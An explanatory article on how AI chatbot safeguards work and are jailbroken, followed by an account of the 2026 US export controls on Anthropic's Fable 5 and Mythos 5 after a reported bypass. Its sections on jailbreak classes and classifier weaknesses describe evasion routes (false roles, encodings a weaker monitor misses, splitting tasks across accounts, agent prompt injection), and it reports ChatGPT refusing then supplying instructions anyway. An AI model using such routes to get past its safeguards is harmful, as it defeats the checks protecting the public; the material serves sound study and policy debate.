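# Jailbreaking of deployed AI chatbots by malicious actors, and the international dispute over access to jailbreaks

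## How chatbot safeguards work and how they are bypassed

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is an app or website built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to answer what users type. These models can also write software, explain laboratory methods and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities can help people break into computers, make weapons, commit fraud or spread propaganda. Companies therefore add safeguards, which are any measures to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

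In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new models from the American company Anthropic after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of one of them, as Anthropic recounted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Most public knowledge of how safeguards work comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies are describing their own products and have an interest in showing that those products are safe enough to sell. They also deliberately withhold information. The account of safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, summarizes a longer internal report and omits details that could help an attacker. The main outside source is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the developers' cooperation.

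### One request, from account to ban

Most people use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. Users reach them through an app or an API, the channel by which other software sends requests. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider has several chances to stop it. But the person who maintains a piece of software and a thief who hopes to break into it could both ask a chatbot, in the same words, to search the software for security flaws.

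A provider knows which account sent a prompt before processing it, and can apply different safeguards to different accounts. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes an ordinary setting, a stricter one for accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk, and a looser one for security professionals it has vetted. Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2026 by releasing one underlying model under two names. It offered Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

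An account does not necessarily identify the person using it, though. A business that builds a product on a hosted model sends all its users' requests under one API key, a secret code that lets software use the model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic lets such businesses choose whether to include an identifier for each user, and it can trace violations more precisely when they do. OpenAI has a similar optional field. An account also does not show whether the person using it is its rightful owner.

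The request then goes to a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the content with a list of threats and blocks whatever falls into the high-risk classes. When the classifiers on Fable 5 flag a request, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Developers also set classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, known as the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

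An input classifier sees only the text of a request, so it cannot verify that someone asking a chatbot to look for flaws in software owns that software. Coverage is also uneven, because developers build classifiers topic by topic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that some models resisted hours of expert effort to jailbreak them on biological weapons but were jailbroken much sooner on other subjects. Even within one subject, models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

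If the classifier lets the request through, it reaches the main model, which may still decline. After its initial training on text, a model has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably refuse requests. Developers then train it on requests that it should and should not answer, including known jailbreaks. The main model has access to more context than the other layers, including earlier turns, attached files and the results of any tools it has used, but it cannot independently verify any of it. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, its refusals can also be incomplete. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, read every answer to 110 surveillance-related prompts by hand and found cases in which ChatGPT stated a refusal and then supplied detailed instructions or working code.

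OpenAI has added an activation classifier, which checks the numbers passing through the model's internal layers while the model is writing its answer. If they resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the internal patterns differ, and it reserves them for higher-risk uses.

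Classifiers also check the finished answer, or each piece of it, because an innocent-looking question can produce a plainly dangerous answer. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's combined checks on requests and answers for GPT-5.6 caught about 95% of the risky biology content and 81% of the risky cybersecurity content. A classifier has to use little enough compute to run on everything, so it is usually a weaker model than the one it guards. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a user and a strong model may therefore be able to converse in a language or encoding that the weaker one does not understand.

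In the remaining layer, providers search stored conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, such as an account that asks for one stage of an attack on Monday and the next on Thursday. For this reason Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. Accounts that cross a threshold go to closer automated review and sometimes to a human. The possible consequences listed in Anthropic's usage policy are a warning, slower or limited service, suspension and termination, but by then the user already has the answers. Reviewers have somewhat more material than the classifiers but face the same ambiguity, and OpenAI concedes that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

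Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. No layer has to be perfect, as long as they do not all fail for the same reason. OpenAI says it trains its models' refusals on biology topics separately from its classifiers, so that a trick that works on one is less likely to work on the other.

### Why jailbreaks are possible

The standard explanation dates from *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper by Wei and colleagues, and names two causes.

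Researchers have called one weakness in chatbot safeguards "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, but they also penalise it for refusing harmless ones, since that makes it less useful. A prompt can exploit the conflict between these aims by surrounding a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions, so that the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. Developers can't remove the conflict by making the model refuse more readily, because it would also refuse more legitimate requests from people such as nurses, novelists and network engineers.

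The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a very wide range of text and can apply them to material in unusual forms. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and what the model learns from them tends not to extend beyond their patterns. As a result, the model can help with some requests that it has not been effectively trained to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested this idea by combining attack techniques that a model could resist individually. The model's resistance did not carry over to the combination, which supports the older explanation.

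These two causes are popular explanations, but how much they explain is uncertain. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis and notes that researchers still do not understand well why particular attacks succeed. They are, however, consistent with evidence that more capable models are not automatically safer. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It judged that the effort a company had put into its defences mattered more. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 attacks and 63 defences, similarly concluded that a model that reliably refuses plainly worded harmful requests may still fail against a jailbreak. Their survey is better evidence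 for this than their experiments, which used two small models.

A third difficulty would remain even if training worked perfectly. Much knowledge is dual use, meaning that the same help can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, ranging from things it means to block for everybody, such as building ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money), to everyday work such as installing security updates. The requests in between are harder to judge. Professional testers use criminals' methods to break into their clients' systems by invitation, and Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The system can't establish either fact from the text of a request, so it has to guess at intent, which users can easily lie about.

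The guess can also be wrong when the user makes no attempt to bypass the safeguards. In the spring of 2026, Hussain put 55 surveillance requests to ChatGPT in plain language, and it gave substantive help with 33. It did the same for 40 of a separate set of 55 prompts written as jailbreaks. The two sets asked for different things, so the difference does not measure the effect of the jailbreaks, and Hussain warns against reading either figure as a general rate for the model.

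Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any system of this kind. These statements run against the companies' commercial interests, so they deserve more weight than the companies' assurances. Anthropic also says that jailbreaks are harder to find and fix than ordinary software flaws. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers, and further training against one jailbreak may not stop similar ones.

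### The classes of jailbreak

Individual jailbreaks become less effective over time. Hussain found that ChatGPT now often refuses the best-known jailbreak phrases from earlier years. Broad classes of jailbreak last longer because each exploits one of the weaknesses described above.

Some users try to bypass safeguards by giving the model a false context or role. They claim the request is for a purpose that would make an answer acceptable, such as teaching, research or fiction, or they tell the model to play a character without its usual limits. The goal of being helpful then conflicts with the goal of refusing.

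*Disguised wording* puts the request in a form that the model can still interpret but that its safety training or the classifiers covered poorly. It works mainly because of mismatched generalization.

A user can split a task into parts that look harmless on their own, ask for each separately, and assemble them elsewhere. OpenAI's description of the threat includes users who spread the parts over several sessions, accounts and products, which defeats any check limited to one conversation.

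Attackers can also persuade a chatbot over many turns. They start with innocent requests and move towards a prohibited one in small steps, or wear down refusals with appeals to emotion, authority or logic. Hussain cites earlier research in which stronger models were sometimes easier to persuade than weaker ones.

In an automated search, a program, often another language model, writes prompts, observes which ones fail and revises them until one gets past the safeguards. Developers use the same method in red-teaming, the authorised attempt to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

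Agents, the versions of these models that browse, run programs and remember earlier work, give attackers more ways to deliver a jailbreak. Hostile instructions can come from a web page the agent reads or a note it stored earlier. Mia and colleagues count such an injected instruction as a jailbreak only if it gets past a safety rule, not if it merely diverts the agent from its owner's task. They also found that filtering the final answer could miss unsafe steps the agent took before producing a harmless-looking reply.

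### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, and uplift

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests without having to be redesigned for each one. Even a universal jailbreak may work on only one company's model, or for questions about hacking but not for questions about biological viruses. Testers also have to check how well the jailbroken model performs, because some techniques make its answers much worse.

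In July 2026, OpenAI argued that narrow jailbreaks are less worrying in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each needs its own jailbreak, the effort required grows exponentially. That depends on whether the attacker can retry after a failure. An attack might have 50 steps, each with a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one failure ends the attempt, the attack succeeds about once in 200 attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.005). If the attacker can simply repeat a failed step, the attack takes about 56 requests on average, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The argument therefore depends heavily on monitoring and bans, which make it harder to retry.

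A narrow jailbreak can also be serious even if it helps with only one step. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the severity of a narrow jailbreak that has produced, for example, a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. By September, OpenAI's account of the threats to Astra also included narrow failures that supply an important step towards severe harm, though OpenAI still put reusable attacks first.

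The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks, existing hacking software and other AI models. Uplift therefore changes as those tools change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been very serious. The same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Uplift also varies with the person, since instructions that greatly expand what a beginner can do may only save an expert a few hours.

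Companies and their critics can look at the same output and disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Days after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced that a prompt had defeated its safeguards, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### Other routes to the same help

A malicious actor may not need a jailbreak, because there are three other ways to get the same help. A stronger classifier does little to prevent any of them.

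The simplest method is to give a false but plausible account of one's purpose. This resembles a false-context jailbreak, and the two overlap in practice, but the difference matters for policy. A false-context jailbreak extracts something the provider's rules forbid giving to ordinary users, whereas a user who lies about their purpose asks for something the rules allow, so the safeguards work as intended. The remedy, so far as there is one, is to verify identity and employment, which is why both companies keep their most permissive settings for vetted customers.

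That makes vetted customers targets for credential theft. Someone who steals a legitimate customer's password or API key, or buys a stolen one, gets whatever access the customer had. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats to Astra.

The last route is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware without going through the provider. Users face no account check and can switch off any classifier that came with the model. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove it with few resources. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Institute found the early evidence encouraging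 but could not yet tell how precise or effective the method would be.

### The dispute

The dispute over jailbreaks is about who should control access to the models and to knowledge of their weaknesses; no side claims that safeguards are perfect. One view is that governments should decide who may use the most capable models, and should be able to withdraw a model when its safeguards fail. Anthropic and several of its partners prefer layered safeguards and a shared severity scale, so that a minor bypass leads to a repair and only a grave one is treated as an emergency. Advocates of publication answer that outsiders cannot check a company's claims about jailbreaks they are not allowed to see. Some of them accept coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after allowing time for a fix. A fourth view concerns people outside the United States, who can lose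 access to a hosted American model overnight through a decision they have no part in, and therefore want open-weight models or models of their own.

Each of these positions depends on factual claims. Layered safeguards are worthwhile only if they are hard to bypass, so it matters how much skill and time it takes to bypass those of a current model. If jailbreaks and stolen accounts are for sale, the individual attacker's skill matters less than who sells them, where, and how well they work. Assessing claims about danger requires a record of what criminals and state-backed actors (groups that investigators judge to work for a government, or in line with one) have done with chatbots so far, and how much the chatbots contributed. A policy that allows access from some countries and not others assumes that a provider or government can tell where users are and keep the excluded ones out.

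## The case for government restriction, and the export controls of June 2026

The view that governments should control access to the most capable models became policy in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never before enforced such controls on access to an AI model.

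### The argument for restriction

The argument begins with the fact that Fable and Mythos share a model, so Fable without its safeguards could do whatever Mythos can do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers and formerly the White House AI "czar", made this point in a post on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes the post as saying that a tester had got past the safeguards that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks recalled that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation and, as quoted by New Kerala (2026), found it "difficult to fathom" how the company could then say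 that a jailbreak of it was not serious.

Attackers also have an advantage over defenders, because a foreign intelligence service needs only one working jailbreak, can search for a long time, and has every reason to keep its findings secret. If safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 independent attempts, an attacker who made 100 attempts would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In the letter that imposed the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave as his reason the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A mistaken restriction is also easier to undo than mistaken access, because a government can lift a restriction within days but can't take back what a foreign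 service has already learned or stolen with the model's help.

Another argument for restriction is that a seller should not be the only judge of whether its product is safe enough to sell. Anthropic sells Fable, and in June it was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts its valuation in May at $965 billion. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", but one can accept the argument without believing the accusation.

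Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written much the same in an essay days earlier. The dispute in June was therefore about how the government had used such a power and whether the facts justified doing so.

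A weak point in the argument is the inference from "a jailbreak exists" to "Mythos is available to anyone". This is sound for a universal jailbreak, but a narrow one leaves most of the safeguards in place, and how much of the model's capability it makes available depends on which behaviour it unblocks.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The company says that it, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations red-teamed Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. According to an article in Lawfare, an unnamed official told the news site Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its new models and that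 the company had declined.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about it, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Amodei then had a day of tense calls with officials including Bessent, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

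The two sides give conflicting accounts of those calls. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to the controls only as "a last resort", after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Bracy repeats the remark in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum, no technical details and no genuine request to cooperate.

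Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It immediately required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

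A second possible motive emerged the next day, when Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, and Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion is plausible, because outsiders had reached the restricted Mythos model in April by using information from a data breach. But a stronger classifier on Fable would not have stopped anyone from getting into Mythos that way.

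Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable remained unavailable.

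Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable became available again worldwide on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

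### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. According to Anthropic's June 30 account, the researchers used prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's milder first statement, on June 12, mentioned a few minor, already known flaws, left out the exploit code, and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it.

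The government took the findings as proof that the barrier between Fable and Mythos had failed. Sacks wrote of a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarizes public reports that the bypass enabled abilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits for them. That would be far more serious than what Anthropic described, because nobody has had a chance to fix an unknown flaw. Anthropic may have described what the researchers obtained, while the reports may have described what officials feared the same method could obtain.

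Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to less capable models. It found that several of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic also says that the other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. On these tasks, then, a jailbroken Fable gave an attacker almost no more help than models already on the market.

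Anthropic ran this test itself and badly wanted to win the dispute, although the government had the Amazon report and could have repeated the test. The test's design is a more important limitation. If weak and strong models all find the same easy flaws, the result is weak evidence of what the strong model would do on harder ones. The government worried that the prompts that worked on Amazon's examples might also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Addressing that worry would require running the technique on Fable with difficult targets.

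Anthropic replies that the technique unblocked a single behaviour inside the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, its judgment fits poorly with the department's decision to treat them as inadequate.

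Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, also read the findings, in a copy that Anthropic showed her, and concluded that the researchers had done defensive work. She wrote "It's not a jailbreak" in a post quoted in *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), called the work "Defense Oriented Prompting", and said that defenders need such capabilities. Her judgement deserves some weight, because she knows the field and does not work for either company. But it concerns the purpose of the prompts, and an attacker could use the same list of flaws. It's also hard to agree that there was no jailbreak, since Anthropic says that the researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards.

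Amazon most likely found a narrow jailbreak with little uplift. As reported, neither Sacks's post nor Lutnick's letter contains an example of Fable finding something that weaker models missed. The evidence is incomplete, though, and officials may have had intelligence about Chinese access that they did not share.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass anyway. By the company's own measurement, it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Moussouris is right about what the prompts were doing, the fix also hinders people who use models to secure software.

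### Whether using a model is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Export Administration Regulations set out these controls, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides their legal basis. BIS normally introduces a new control by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular kind of export.

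Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment, to stop sales to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth, since it applied to every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but they know of no earlier case in which this concern was used to justify a licence requirement for every country and every use. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies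 that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. It makes sense for an engineer who studies secret blueprints and may take the knowledge home, but it less clearly covers someone who types a question into a chatbot.

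Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered three things the government might be controlling. The clearest candidate is the model's weights, its trained parameters. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government. The second candidate is dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition. The broadest is any access to the running model, which the letter appeared to treat as an export.

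Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this last theory a considerable stretch. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code. Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay answers that programmers can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If laborious extraction doesn't make a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a chatbot.

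BIS's own advisory opinions also count against the theory. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that using software remotely, without receiving the software's code or technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown's lawyers infer from the bill that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt.

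Rozenshtein thought the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called its basis "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular kinds of answer, which weakens what may have been the government's best argument.

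Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended the disruption but did not settle whether BIS can impose such controls again.

### Objections and replies

The most widely supported objection was that the government had no published standard. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. On June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what technical evaluations lay behind the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency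 and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial reply at a House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026). He said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one. He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. When a Republican asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

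A better defence of the order than Kessler's is that writing a rule takes months, and a government that believes a dangerous capability is loose can't wait that long. Mayer Brown's lawyers similarly say that Commerce used the tools it had, and that it could still publish a more precise control once it knows which technical features matter. But the need for speed justifies secrecy and improvisation for only a short time, and it doesn't explain why the government couldn't publish its reasoning afterwards.

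Security professionals were more concerned about the harm to defenders. About 80 executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the order had taken the best models away from defenders for no real gain in safety.

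Those claims are in tension. If other models find flaws about as well, attackers gain little from a jailbroken Fable, but defenders also lose little without it. The government's case has a similar problem, because the more dangerous it thought Mythos was, the more it should have worried about taking it from the people who repair software. The loss was probably uneven. Fable's classifiers already blocked most searches for vulnerabilities, so losing it mattered mainly to people who used it for other work. The organizations that had been using Mythos 5 for defence lost more, and the exemption of June 26 did address their loss, though late.

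The order may also have made companies less candid. Ma quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that AI developers might keep more models in-house and tell the government less about possible weaknesses. Anthropic had warned officials about Mythos early and given them access to it, but still received the letter. A restriction policy depends on early warnings from developers, who usually know most about their own models. Murphy's claim is a prediction, however, and on June 30 Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

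Some critics suspected that the export controls were politically motivated. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. When the controls were announced, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated that the Pentagon had already thrown Anthropic out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were so frightened of the model and thought they were trying to hurt a company they disliked.

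Sacks denied this, writing that anyone who tied the order to the earlier disputes was "wrong" and that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and expected an easy solution. Two facts support him. The complaint came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but also has a large financial stake in its success, and within two weeks the government had asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, is a severe critic of the administration, but its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The motive may well have been mixed. Without published criteria, outsiders have no good way to tell a security decision from a grudge, so there is reason to want such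 criteria whatever one thinks of this administration.

### The voluntary framework and the charge of licensing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the president had taken a gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under one clause, the scheme cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

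That clause responded to existing objections. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after phone calls from Sacks and technology executives, and the final version cut the government's access period from 90 days. Some objectors feared that a voluntary review would become licensing, according to another article in Lawfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that a major developer can decline to take part in a voluntary review, and the government may then learn about a dangerous model only when everyone else does.

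The controls on Anthropic changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, after telling the government which partners were taking part. It said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had planned an open launch and wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. At the July hearing a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler answered that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

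Critics on both the left and the right call the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argues that the executive order had been setting up involuntary approval from the start and that the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress focuses on the potential for abuse, warning that a president using secret criteria could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

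"Licensing" fairly describes how the GPT-5.6 launch worked, since OpenAI waited for permission before releasing the model, but it overstates the government's legal power. OpenAI complied with a request. If a company refused one, the government would have to rely on the same export-control theory that lawyers doubt. The arrangement will last as long as no large developer wants to challenge that theory in court, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid doing so.

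The government has published less about its testing. In June it reportedly told the Commerce Department's model-testing body to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). It finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the large companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

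This secrecy weakens the case for restriction. Supporters rightly say that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. But if the government's tests, thresholds and results are all secret, the public can't check the government's judgment either. Officials have a reason to classify some of the material, since a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers. That reason does not obviously apply to the list of participating companies or the procedure for developers to contest a decision.

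The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. In September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not say which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration had agreed with Protect Democracy in September on the release of documents, but by early November it was declining to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

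## The case for layered safeguards and severity ratings

Developers such as Anthropic don't expect to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so they try to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, notice when people use them, ban the accounts and fix the weakness. Anthropic also argues that companies and governments need a common scale for telling trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

### Raising the attacker's costs

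The claim that no model can be immune has some theoretical support. According to Resilient Cyber's essay *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reached the same conclusion from the way models learn in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). A model infers from examples which requests to refuse, so the boundary it learns is only approximate and it answers some harmful requests.

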